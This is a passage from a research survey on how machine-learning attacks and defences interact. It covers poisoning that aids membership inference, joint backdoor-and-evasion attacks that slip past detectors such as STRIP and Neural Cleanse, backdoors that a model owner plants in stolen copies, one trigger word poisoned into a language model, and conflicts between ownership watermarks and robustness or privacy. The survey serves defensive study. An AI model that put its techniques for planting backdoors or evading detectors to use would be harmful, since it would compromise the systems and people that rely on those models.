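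The attacker can widen this gap by adding copies of the image with a wrong label. The model then learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original, if it is in the data, becomes an outlier with an unusually large influence. With 16 mislabelled copies, the probability of "ship" was never above 2.4% when the original was absent, but reached 28.5% when it was present. Across 250 target images, eight copies of each raised the share of members the attacker identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each set of eight was about 0.03% of the training data.

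Poisoning had the largest effect on the images that had seemed safest. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify, four poisoned copies raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. The approach also worked on text, where 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to recover a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230.

A defender who looks for poisoning by checking accuracy might miss it, since accuracy fell only from 92% to 88% even with all 250 images under attack at once. However, a search for repeated images with suspicious labels might find the poison, because Tramèr and colleagues didn't require their attacker to be stealthy. Giving four copies of an image four different wrong labels made the attack less effective than it was without poisoning when false alarms had to be rare. Limiting how much loss any one example could contribute to training also weakened the attack,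 and adding more than one poisoned copy then became counterproductive.

Tramèr and colleagues say that differentially private training would prevent the attack. Here the attacker wants to learn about one record, which is the case its guarantee covers, and the guarantee holds whatever else is in the training set, including poison. The definition of differential privacy implies

$$\text{true positive rate} \ \le\ e^{\epsilon_{dp}} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta_{dp}.$$

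With differential privacy at $\epsilon_{dp}=3$ and $\delta_{dp}=10^{-5}$, the attacker could identify at most about 2% of members (far below 59%) at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the loss of accuracy would remain.

### Attacks that change both the model and the input

A backdoor attack already involves two changes, one to the model and one to the image that carries the trigger. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, asked what happens if the attacker optimises both together:

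$$\min_{\theta \in M} \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t)\Big].$$

Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $M$ is the set of models that still behave normally on other images. Both the search over images and the search over weights help the attacker, whereas in adversarial training they work against each other.

In tests on photographs of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited each kind of change to a fifth of its maximum. Altering only the image gave the attacker's target class a probability of about 0.25, and altering only the model gave about 0.4. Altering both, each up to its limit, gave more than 0.8. Some advantage was inevitable because the joint attack allowed more total change, but the result also exceeded 0.65, the sum of the two separate results.

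They explain this with geometry. To get an image misclassified, the attacker can push it across the boundary between classes or bend the boundary around it. Bending the boundary also misclassifies other images in a region shaped like the cap of a sphere. If the image moves a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the cap can be $1-z$ of its original height. By their formula, this multiplies the volume of a shallow cap in $d$ dimensions by roughly $(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$. With $d=50$, moving the image a twentieth of the way removes nearly three quarters of the cap's volume.

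Their measurements on traffic signs show a similar pattern. When the attacker also changed the image, by 5% of what a pure evasion attack would need, the altered model made nearly 50% fewer errors on other signs. The absolute reduction was small, because altering the model alone had lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. The attacker benefited more from avoiding detection, since neither the image nor the model had to look very strange. On CIFAR-10, with one balance between image and model changes, two detectors of altered images caught 29% and 43% of attacks, and a detector of altered models caught 29%.

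Pang, Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, later compared the method with other backdoor attacks in *TROJANZOO*. For triggers that were 90% transparent, joint optimisation raised the attack success rate by over 60% compared with a fixed trigger. But the stronger triggers were easier for some detectors to find. One detector, STRIP, overlays the suspect image on clean ones and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes. It caught 99% of images from the joint attack, but only 7% of those with a simple BadNets trigger. The team could tune the joint attack to evade STRIP, but this made the model easier to detect with ABS, which examines neurons. Results for adversarial training as a repair also differed between the two studies. After it was applied, the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time on skin lesions in the first study, but its success rate fell from 100% to about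 10% in the second.

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, by Liu, Khalil and colleagues, presents AdvTrojan, an attack designed to pass tests that check for only one threat. The infected network resists adversarial examples until the trigger appears, and then becomes as easy to fool as an ordinary network. The trigger alone doesn't change the network's answer, so a detector that searches for answer-changing patches has little to find. Adversarial changes without the trigger often fail, so the network appears robust in a robustness test.

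| Result for the infected network | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Accuracy under evasion alone | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
| Accuracy under the combined attack | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |
| Attack images missed by Neural Cleanse | 83.77% | 87.84% | 100% |
| Attack images missed by STRIP | 80% | 93% | 100% |
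| Attack images missed by both detectors joined | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 39.82% on CIFAR-10 wouldn't look suspicious, since Mądry and colleagues' genuinely robust network scored 46%. STRIP's inventors had reported that it missed almost no images with ordinary triggers, but the later benchmark shows that this result depends heavily on the trigger. A certified defence did no better, with accuracy below 0.4% on all three data sets.

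The last row of the table is a problem for advocates of integrated defence. The joined detector uses Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger and passes the result to STRIP, so STRIP works from an inaccurate pattern when the reconstruction is poor. Pang and colleagues had proposed this combination and found only a marginal gain against their own attack. Liu and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for patterns that make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but this also failed. Connecting two existing defences is evidently not enough to stop an attack that exploits both weaknesses.

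AdvTrojan also has limits. The attacker poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, and found it harder to make the network give a specific wrong answer than just any wrong answer. The network gave the attacker's chosen class 52% to 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the class, and 10% to 72% of the time on digits.

### A backdoor in the stolen copy

The owner of a model can also use poisoning against a thief. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) altered a model's answers so that any surrogate trained on them would inherit a backdoor. The thief supplies the images, so the owner can't add a trigger to them and can change only the answers.

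The method replaces the model's final layer and trains the new one by simulating a theft. A small stand-in network learns from the layer's outputs, as a thief's copy would. The owner then finds a patch that pushes the stand-in's predictions towards a chosen class, and adjusts the layer to make the patch more effective on the stand-in while keeping the layer's ordinary outputs accurate. After these steps are repeated, the outputs look normal, but a copy trained on them acquires the weakness.

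Wang and colleagues tested five extraction methods on four image data sets, with 30,000 queries each. The patch made the stolen copies classify between 57% and 92% of images as the owner's chosen class. It worked even when the thief used only labels, and when the copy had a different architecture from the original. The owner could use the patch to identify a copy or to make it fail on demand.

Wang and Luan cite this as a case in which a backdoor makes extraction less effective, which is true only in a limited sense. The surrogates lost less than five percentage points of accuracy compared with those stolen from an undefended model, so a thief who tested one on ordinary images would probably be satisfied. The surrogate loses its value when the owner uses the patch, or when the thief learns that the owner can use it.

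By then, other people may depend on the copy. Suppose the competitor sells its stolen road-sign network to a carmaker. The drivers have stolen nothing, but anyone who learns the pattern might be able to make their cars misread a sign, and the owner cannot guarantee that the pattern will stay secret. A printed sticker might not work, since the experiments used digital patches in a fixed position. Wang and colleagues treat the copy's errors as the thief's problem and count the damage to the thief's reputation as part of the deterrent.

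The carmaker might not find the backdoor either. One detector could not tell triggered images from clean ones, and a method that prunes suspect neurons left the backdoor working. Wang and colleagues present these results as strengths, since a thief would run the same checks. But a backdoor that is hard to detect also makes the defence more dangerous for innocent users.

The owner's honest customers are also at risk. Wang and colleagues assume that a thief's queries look like anyone else's, so every customer receives the altered answers. A customer with permission to train a model on them would get the backdoor too. The patch can also work against the victim model, which is the one the owner runs as a service. On CIFAR-10, its effectiveness against that model rose abruptly once the patch was larger than 6 by 6 pixels. Adi and colleagues' watermark would be safer because it creates no pattern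 that works on every photograph, but a surrogate may not inherit it.

### Who can reach both training and use

Extraction followed by evasion needs only a customer's access, so attacks can interact even if nobody outside the company ever touches the training data. HoneypotNet doesn't need an attacker who can interfere with the owner's training either, because the owner controls the answers and the thief trains a model on them. Neither case is open to the objection that combined attacks assume an unrealistically powerful attacker, who can interfere with training and then come back to attack the finished model.

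The objection is stronger against the other attacks, but access to the finished model is usually easy to get. Anyone can upload a photograph to the road-sign service or put a sticker on a sign. An ordinary backdoor also requires someone to plant it and someone to show the trigger, so a company that takes backdoors seriously already assumes this kind of attacker. The combined attacks differ in how much control over training they need.

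Poisoning for membership inference needs the least from the attacker, who contributes a few records once and then queries the model. Tramèr and colleagues also consider hospitals that pool their records to train a shared model. To simulate this, they gave two parties equal amounts of data and had one mislabel its entire share. When the attacker identified half of the other party's records without poisoning, it also wrongly flagged 24% of the records not used in training. Poisoning reduced this to 3%. Cryptography that lets the parties train together without revealing their data would not help, because a party could still choose harmful data.

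To carry out the joint attack of Pang and colleagues, an attacker must control the model's weights. This is realistic when a developer builds on a network from an untrusted source, and the TrojanZoo team cites an estimate that over 13.7% of deep learning projects on GitHub reused a pretrained network in 2016. Liu and colleagues add the cases of dishonest insiders and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server. An attacker who compromises a phone could use it to send malicious updates and later to attack the shared model.

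AdvTrojan is much less plausible for an outsider who can only plant pictures on the web. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced would have given a buyer control of 0.01% of a large image collection, and AdvTrojan's attacker used a share at least a thousand times as large. The road-sign company is exposed to extraction followed by evasion once it accepts customers. Its exposure to AdvTrojan depends mostly on whether it starts from a network someone else trained.

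## Does resistance to adversarial examples make poisoning easier?

Defences can interact, just as attacks can. The road-sign company might use adversarial training to resist evasion while downloading some of its training images from the web, and it would want to know whether adversarial training changes its risk from poisoning. In some experiments, adversarial training made a backdoor several times more likely to work, but in others it removed the backdoor almost completely.

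### The claim that robust networks learn triggers more easily

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one normally and the other adversarially. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack kept every label correct. To make the network misread other digits as 7, for instance, an attacker would add a small sticker to the corner of some real 7s and change nothing else. After training, they measured how often the attack succeeded on other images with the sticker.

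| Result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 93.4% | 48.9% | 18.4% |
| Attack success at 5% poison, ordinary training | 17.2% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| Attack success at 5% poison, adversarial training | 67.2% | 99.9% | 65.4% |
| Attack success at 1% poison, ordinary training | 8.4% | 15.2% | 0.6% |
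| Attack success at 1% poison, adversarial training | 52.6% | 88.9% | 20.8% |

Other triggers gave the same pattern. A single-pixel sticker worked 31% of the time on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 70% after adversarial training. The success rate of a trigger that removed the blue from a small region rose from 34% to 72%. Weng and colleagues still found the effect when they varied the size of the network, the way of measuring the perturbation and the attack used in training. They also found it with a certified defence, which raised the sticker's success rate on MNIST from 36% to 92%.

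In a few results, backdoor success did not closely track robustness. The team also added layers that filter noise from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, these layers alone left robust accuracy at zero, yet the sticker's success rate rose from 64% to almost 100%. On MNIST, the same layers combined with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 91% and a sticker success rate of 21%, barely above the 17% for ordinary training.

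Weng and colleagues explain the main result by the features each network uses. An ordinary network can recognise a class from faint patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. An attack can alter these patterns within its perturbation limit, so adversarial training makes the network rely more on strong, visible features. A sticker that appears only on 7s is also a strong feature, so the network learns it. As evidence, the team compared saliency maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. The robust network's maps followed visible shapes more closely. The explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also made the blue-removal trigger more effective, and the team describes that trigger as a non-robust feature.

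### What the reviewers disputed

NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, also published a meta-review questioning how Weng and colleagues had phrased their finding. According to the meta-review, they had shown that robust networks rely on different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the label. This is a narrower claim than a general trade-off, in which any gain in resistance to evasion would reduce resistance to backdoors, whatever the trigger.

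One NeurIPS reviewer also objected that the evidence for the cause was a single image example. Another objected that poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning half of the target class, which is not very realistic, but accepted that the results at lower rates supported the same conclusion. The second reviewer considered the effect real and asked how a mislabelled trigger would behave under robust training.

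The reviewers also objected to the claim that adversarial training defeats existing backdoor defences. Weng and colleagues had tested two methods that look for poisoned images by their unusual internal representations. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, when poison made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, about 50%, 11% and 5% of the images that one method removed were poisoned, roughly what removing images at random would achieve. But the team compared this with an ordinary network trained on mislabelled poison. Because both the training and the attack differed, the comparison can't show how much of the failure came from adversarial training.

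The same problem affects their more encouraging result. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method, left a complex trigger working 39% of the time on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but only 1% of the time on an adversarially trained one. Again, the poison was mislabelled for the ordinary network and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained one.

Other papers sometimes repeated the claim without these qualifications. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) cites Weng and colleagues for the finding that adversarial training "may increase the risks of backdoor attacks", but omits the condition about labels.

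### Digits with false labels

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) reports the opposite result on MNIST. The attacker stamped an X in the corner of some digits and gave them a false label. The X could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adversarial training used the same limit. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked every time, whether poison made up 5% or 30% of the data. With adversarial training, it worked at most 6% of the time for each of the ten target digits.

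The adversarially trained network seems not to have learned the false labels. When the target was 0, it misclassified 2% of its training images without poison, 7% with 5% poison, 17% with 15% and 22% with 20%, so its error rose by exactly the share of poison. An ordinary network's training error stayed at 1% because it learned the false labels as well as the correct ones.

The robust network could not fit both because the trigger is small enough for the inner search to add or remove during training. The search can add the X to a clean 3 labelled "3", or remove it from a poisoned 3 labelled "0", so the network would have to classify the same picture in two different ways. It does better overall by ignoring the X and not fitting the labels on the poisoned images.

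Manoj and Blum proved a formal version of this. Suppose the defender knows which changes the attacker may make, those changes never alter an image's true class, and the defender can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Given enough data and a limit on the classifiers' complexity, the defender will either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or see a high training loss and reject the data. They concede that finding the best classifier may be computationally intractable, and that their own MNIST experiment may not satisfy the assumptions.

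Unlike Weng and colleagues' experiment, this one used false labels and a trigger that fitted within the training budget, so it can't show which difference mattered.

### Why a patch and a faint pattern respond differently

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, separated some of these factors by varying the trigger and the perturbation used in training. They compared two ways of adding a trigger pattern $t$ to an image $x$:

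$$\tilde x_{\text{patch}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t, \qquad \tilde x_{\text{blend}} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A patch replaces a few pixels completely, while a blend changes the whole image slightly, by an amount that $\alpha$ controls.

On a scale from 0 to 255, a white patch changes a grey pixel from 120 to 255, a difference of 135. Blending the same pixel with a trigger pixel of 200 at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives $0.9 \times 120 + 0.1 \times 200 = 128$, a difference of only 8. If adversarial training can change each pixel by up to 4, it can raise the clean pixel to 124 and lower the blended one to 124, making them identical. If the poisoned image has a false label, the network is again trained on one picture with two labels and cannot rely on the trigger.

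The patch survives the same treatment. The clean pixel can rise to 124 and the white one can fall to 251, which leaves them 127 apart. They would meet only with a budget of about 68, far above the usual 8. The training also damages faint patterns elsewhere in the image, which makes the patch a more useful clue by comparison. With correct labels, nothing in the training data contradicts it.

Another kind of adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Gao and colleagues call this spatial adversarial training. A small distortion can destroy a checkerboard three pixels wide, but a cartoon blended across the whole picture keeps its overall shape. Their CIFAR-10 results match this account:

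| Training | Patch: attack success | Blended cartoon: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98% |
| Pixel values changed by up to 4/255 | Remains high | 5% |
| Pixels moved slightly | 3% | About 80% |

The successful defences reduced accuracy on clean images from about 95% to 84% when defending against the patch and 87% against the blend. Replacing the worst-case search with random changes worked poorly. At similar levels of accuracy, the patch still worked 45% of the time and the blend 57%.

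A backdoor trigger need not be invisible, so it can change an image more than an evasion budget allows. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, require only that a person would still recognise the image. They conclude that resistance to small adversarial changes does not effectively remove backdoors, which is correct for a trigger like a bright sticker but too broad for one blended faintly into the image.

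### A disagreement about large budgets

Gao and colleagues also tested patches with correct labels, as Weng and colleagues had. Attack success rose with the training budget and reached 100% at 12/255, which supports the original claim. However, it fell to nearly zero at 16/255, where accuracy on clean images also dropped to about 70%. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings "incomplete" because they did not account for the size of the budget.

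That criticism is not quite fair, because Weng and colleagues had tested a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. They used a different network and poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the share in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The larger share may explain the different results, but neither team tested this directly. Besides its other drawbacks, a larger budget is therefore an unreliable way to remove a patch backdoor.

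An owner who doesn't know the trigger could combine the two kinds of perturbation. Gao and colleagues did this against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and cut average attack success from 97% to 2%, but average accuracy also fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, average attack success fell from 98% to 5%, though one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time and accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. Differentially private training did much worse on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success of 76% and accuracy of 71%, so limiting each record's influence did not reliably stop these larger batches of poisoned data.

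The combined method's results have two weaknesses as evidence that one defence can cover both threats. First, the method limited changes in pixel values to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, and Gao and colleagues measured clean accuracy and attack success but not robust accuracy. A network that ignores triggers might still be easy to fool with adversarial examples. Second, they did not test the combined method against an attacker who planned for the defence. They ran that test only on pixel-value training, at 8/255. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, but it was not a demanding test, because its best success rate against ordinary training was only 49%.

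### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

Adversarial training has a stronger guarantee against attackers who want the model to perform badly on everything. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a different team from the one that studied normally trained models, considered an attacker who slightly alters correctly labelled training images. Let $\hat x$ be the altered version of an image $x$, with no pixel changed by more than $\epsilon$. They prove that

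$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(\hat x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The left side is the loss on clean images, and the right side is what adversarial training minimises on the poisoned ones. The inequality holds because the original image lies within $\epsilon$ of the altered one, so the highest loss in that range, which the inner search looks for, is at least as high as the original's. The proof requires correct labels and a defence budget at least as large as the attacker's, though a much larger budget may make the bound loose.

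On CIFAR-10, six such attacks cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to between 9% and 61%. Adversarial training on the same poisoned images gave between 83% and 87%, about the same as its 85% on clean data. One attack added the same faint random pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class. Ordinary training then gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, because the network had learned the patterns instead of the objects. Adversarial training gave 85%.

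This attack is close to a whole-image trigger with correct labels, so correct labels alone do not make adversarial training harmful. The trigger's size relative to the budget must also matter.

The same group then attacked adversarial training itself in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The poisoner makes each training image easier to classify by strengthening the faint patterns that already predict its label. Suppose such a pattern has average strength $\eta$, which the poisoner raises to $\eta+\epsilon$. Adversarial training with budget $\epsilon$ can subtract only $\epsilon$, which leaves $\eta$, so the pattern remains useful to the network. Once the network is in use, an attacker starts from a clean image, where the pattern has strength $\eta$, and can reverse it with a change larger than $\eta$.

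On CIFAR-10, this poisoning cut robust accuracy from 47% to 35% but raised clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, from 82% to 88%. A company that checked only clean accuracy would think its data had improved. Tao and colleagues prove that a defence budget of $2\epsilon$ is always sufficient, because the poisoner can move a training image by $\epsilon$ and a later attacker can move a test image by another $\epsilon$. In practice, increasing the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 brought robust accuracy back up to 49%, with clean accuracy at 80%.

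The main results are for an attacker who alters the entire training set. This is plausible if an organisation perturbs data before releasing it so that competitors cannot use it to build a robust model. It is less plausible for the road-sign company, which has its own photographs. When 80% of the training images were clean, the poisoning caused no measurable loss of robust accuracy.

### What the 2024 theorem proves

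Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, asked whether a task can support both a defence against adversarial inputs and a watermark made from a backdoor that the owner plants. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- **A watermark.** The owner can make an accurate model and a set of test queries that look ordinary. Someone who takes the model cannot answer enough of these queries correctly, but someone who trains independently can.
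- **An adversarial defence.** The defender can make an accurate model that, when an attacker sends queries, either keeps its error low or detects the attack.
- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can make ordinary-looking queries that cause errors in every model that a party with similar resources can train.

In the proof, watermarking is a game between an owner, who supplies a model and queries, and an opponent, who tries to answer correctly or detect the test. Each side has limited computation, so the game has finitely many strategies and must have an equilibrium. If the opponent does well enough at equilibrium, a defender can run the opponent's strategy on incoming queries and raise an alarm when it detects a test or when its answers differ too often from the model's. If the opponent does badly, the owner's queries provide either a watermark or a transferable attack, depending on whether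 independently trained models can answer them.

If training takes an amount of computation $S$, the theorem guarantees a watermark or a defence only against adversaries who use less than roughly $\sqrt S$. Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that defenders use about $T^2$ computation against an attacker who can use $T$. The theorem also assumes a fixed source of data, two possible labels and parties who can see the whole model. The formal version does not guarantee the result for every large input size.

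The theorem guarantees at least one of its options, but a task can have more than one. Głuch and colleagues show that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computation, whenever the rule to be learned comes from a sufficiently simple class. For some of these tasks, a watermark also exists if the thief has little computing power. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that resistance to adversarial examples makes backdoors easier to plant. It also allows a defence to refuse suspicious queries, which adversarial training doesn't do, and its watermark comes from someone who controls the model, not from an outsider who poisons data.

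Transferable attacks exist too, but the team's example relies on encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. The example also falls slightly outside the main theorem because one input can have several valid answers. The team also proves that any task with such an attack must be computationally hard in a way related to cryptography. These results don't determine how a particular image classifier will respond to a sticker.

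### When the trade-off holds and when it reverses

Adversarial training makes a backdoor easier to plant when the poisoned images have correct labels and the trigger changes a few pixels by much more than the training budget. The evidence is strongest for budgets up to 12/255 on small colour photographs. With false labels, a strong patch already works almost every time after ordinary training, so adversarial training can't make the attack much easier. The usual kind of adversarial training doesn't remove the backdoor either.

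The trade-off reverses when the changes made to images during adversarial training can erase the trigger or add it to clean images. Training against small changes in pixel values works against faint patterns spread over the whole image, and training against small movements of pixels works against patches. Adversarial training also protects accuracy when an attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled data, but preserving robust accuracy as well may require training against changes up to twice as large as the attacker's. The trade-off still applies to a road-sign company that trains against pixel-value changes of 8/255 and worries about stickers, and high robust accuracy would not reveal the problem.

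## When protection against theft conflicts with other defences

The road-sign company may want to prove that a rival's network is a copy of its own while also resisting evasion or keeping individual training photographs private. To test whether these aims are compatible, Szyller and Asokan combined each of three ownership checks (a backdoor watermark, radioactive data and dataset inference) with adversarial training and with differentially private training. Three of the six pairs conflicted. Other researchers have found conflicting results on whether adversarial training makes a model easier to steal.

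### How the study defined conflict

Suppose model $m_1$ has only the first defence, $m_2$ has only the second, and $c$ has both. Each defence has a score $\phi$, such as robust accuracy, and a limit $t$ on how far that score may fall. The defences are compatible if

$$\phi_1(m_1)-\phi_1(c) < t_1, \qquad \phi_2(m_2)-\phi_2(c) < t_2, \qquad \phi_{acc}(m_i)-\phi_{acc}(c) < t_{acc},$$

where $\phi_{acc}$ is ordinary accuracy and $m_i$ stands for either single-defence model. They conflict if any of these conditions fails. Szyller and Asokan set the limit at 10 percentage points for ordinary and robust accuracy, and at 30 for the watermark. The other two checks have fixed pass marks. Radioactive data needs a loss difference of at least 0.01, and dataset inference needs a p-value of at most 0.001.

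The baseline is always a model with one defence, not an undefended model, so damage that a defence does by itself never counts as a conflict, however severe.

The experiments used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The watermark was 100 randomly labelled images from a different collection. For CIFAR-10, these were German traffic signs. Radioactive data marked 10% of the training images. Szyller and Asokan trained each model with a single defence five times and each model with a pair of defences ten times, for a total of more than 1,000 models. When a score changed, they also used a statistical test to check whether the change was within the limit.

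### What happened on CIFAR-10

| Ownership check | Score alone | With adversarial training | With private training | Robust accuracy (82% without the check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark: trigger images matched | 97% | 97% | 12% | 65% |
| Radioactive data: loss difference | 0.202 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 81% |
| Dataset inference: p-value | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | Stays high |

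The watermark survived adversarial training, but the watermarked network was easier to fool with adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 on Fashion-MNIST (from 69% to 51%). On MNIST it fell by only 7, which is within the limit.

Adding the watermark cut the adversarially trained network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 78%, which explains part of the 17-point loss in its accuracy under attack. Without the watermark, about 93% of the network's correct answers stayed correct under attack, and with the watermark, about 83% did. By this reckoning, roughly nine of the 17 points come from lower ordinary accuracy and eight from greater vulnerability.

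The starting figure of 82% is also surprisingly high. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached only 46% against a slightly smaller perturbation, so Szyller and Asokan may have measured robustness with a weak attack. A stronger attack would probably lower both the starting and final figures, and could change the gap between them.

With radioactive data, by contrast, robust accuracy hardly changed but the mark disappeared. The mark consists of small changes to images, much like adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training alters every training image again, so the network doesn't learn the mark.

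Private training reduced accuracy on the watermark to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The watermark consists of randomly labelled traffic signs, which the network can learn only by memorising them, and that takes the large gradients that private training clips. But this is a weak test, because private training alone had already cut ordinary accuracy from 92% to 38%. Such a network is too inaccurate to sell, so its failure to learn a watermark is little evidence that an accurate private network would fail too.

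Watermarks were better evidence of theft on the simpler data sets. Private networks were 98% accurate on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST, but matched only 36% and 30% of the trigger images. Both results count as conflicts under the 30-point limit, but the owner might still be able to show that a model was stolen. If a model that wasn't stolen gave random answers, it would match 30 or more of 100 trigger images about once in 40 million tries. It would match 12 or more nearly 30% of the time, so only the CIFAR-10 watermark had lost its value as evidence. If a thief tries to remove a weakened watermark, though, it can lose fewer matches before it stops being useful as evidence.

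Unlike the watermark, radioactive data survived private training. Szyller and Asokan's explanation is that many marked images push the network in the same few directions. Clipping limits each image's influence, but not the combined influence of 5,000 images that push the same way.

A later experiment with backdoors fits this account. In *AMULET*, a code library for testing such interactions, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a trigger word in the training data of a language model with three billion parameters. Private training at $\epsilon_{dp}=1$ cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 2% when 67 of the 67,349 records were poisoned, but the attack still succeeded 99% of the time when 3,367 were. As a proportion of the training data, a watermark of 100 images among 50,000 is closer to the smaller attack, while radioactive data is closer to the larger one.

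### Why a watermark helps an evasion attack

Szyller and Asokan found the loss of robustness surprising because they had chosen trigger images unlike the training data. They conjecture that the network still represents both kinds of image similarly. The random labels would then create small pockets of wrong answers near ordinary images, and an attacker would only have to push an image into one of them.

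Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, found the same problem in networks without adversarial training. They used Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and an attack that applies one pattern of up to 200 changed pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, to every image. The attack fooled an unmarked network 2% of the time. It succeeded 67% to 83% of the time against networks with three of four existing watermarks, and 12% of the time against a network with the fourth.

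The attacker did not need to know the secret trigger. The attack aimed at no particular class, but on networks with one of the watermarks, many of the altered images ended up in the classes the owner had used for the watermark. Trigger reconstruction works in a similar way, so an attacker can use that defence against an owner's watermark.

The watermark that did best includes adversarial training on its own trigger images, which probably made it look better in the comparison. When Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained a network with this watermark and one without it on the main data, the watermarked network was still less robust.

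### Dataset inference and innocent parties

Dataset inference was the only check that passed every test. It doesn't alter the owner's model, so it can't make the model easier to fool. But a low p-value is evidence of theft only if models that weren't stolen don't produce one too.

Szyller and Asokan split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves, one for the owner and one for an unrelated developer. The developer's model was trained on none of the owner's images, but the check still gave it a p-value of $10^{-12}$, far below the 0.001 needed for an accusation.

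Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, explain how earlier tests missed this. The method's inventors trained their "innocent" model on the same public images used to fit the check's distance classifier, which made innocent models look easier to recognise than they are. With separate data, the average p-value for an innocent model was about $10^{-8}$ on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-2}$ on CIFAR-100. At the 0.001 threshold, only the CIFAR-10 figure would lead to an accusation.

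They also prove, under certain assumptions, that two networks with the same structure, trained on different samples from the same source, will often place an image at similar distances from their decision boundaries. A rival could have such a network if it photographed the same roads as the road-sign company or bought images from the same supplier. Checking with more of the private images strengthened the false accusation and would also reveal more of the owner's data.

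A real thief can escape detection by using adversarial training. Szyller and colleagues tested this with a thief who had the owner's entire training set, which should make detection easiest. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, so the theft went undetected. The thief's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

This result is consistent with the first study, in which the owner did the adversarial training and could fit the distance classifier to a robust network. In the second study, the owner fitted the classifier to an ordinary network, and the thief's robust network had different boundaries. A check that works with the owner's adversarial training may therefore fail when a thief uses adversarial training. Szyller and colleagues tried adding noise to the verification queries to catch the thief. To protect innocent developers, they tried a larger classifier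 and more data for fitting it. None of these changes solved the problem.

Duddu and colleagues' survey of combined defences cites earlier work in which another kind of fingerprint, made from adversarial examples, failed when either the owner or the thief used adversarial training.

### Attempts to remove the conflicts

Szyller and Asokan first tried weaker settings. On Fashion-MNIST, cutting the adversarial training budget from 0.25 to 0.1 ended the conflict with the watermark, but left the network open to attacks that make larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, the conflict remained even with a smaller budget. Using 25 trigger images instead of 100 improved robust accuracy, but the improvement was large enough to meet the limits only on MNIST. With private training, watermark accuracy did not rise above 50% at any of the three privacy budgets they tried. Marking up to 35% of the images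 didn't make radioactive data compatible with adversarial training either, and it lowered ordinary accuracy.

They then gave the ownership mark its own optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The network still learned the main data through adversarial or private training, but it learned the mark through ordinary training. This did little to reduce the two conflicts with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with the watermark rose only from 65% to 69%, and the radioactive signal from 0.003 to 0.004.

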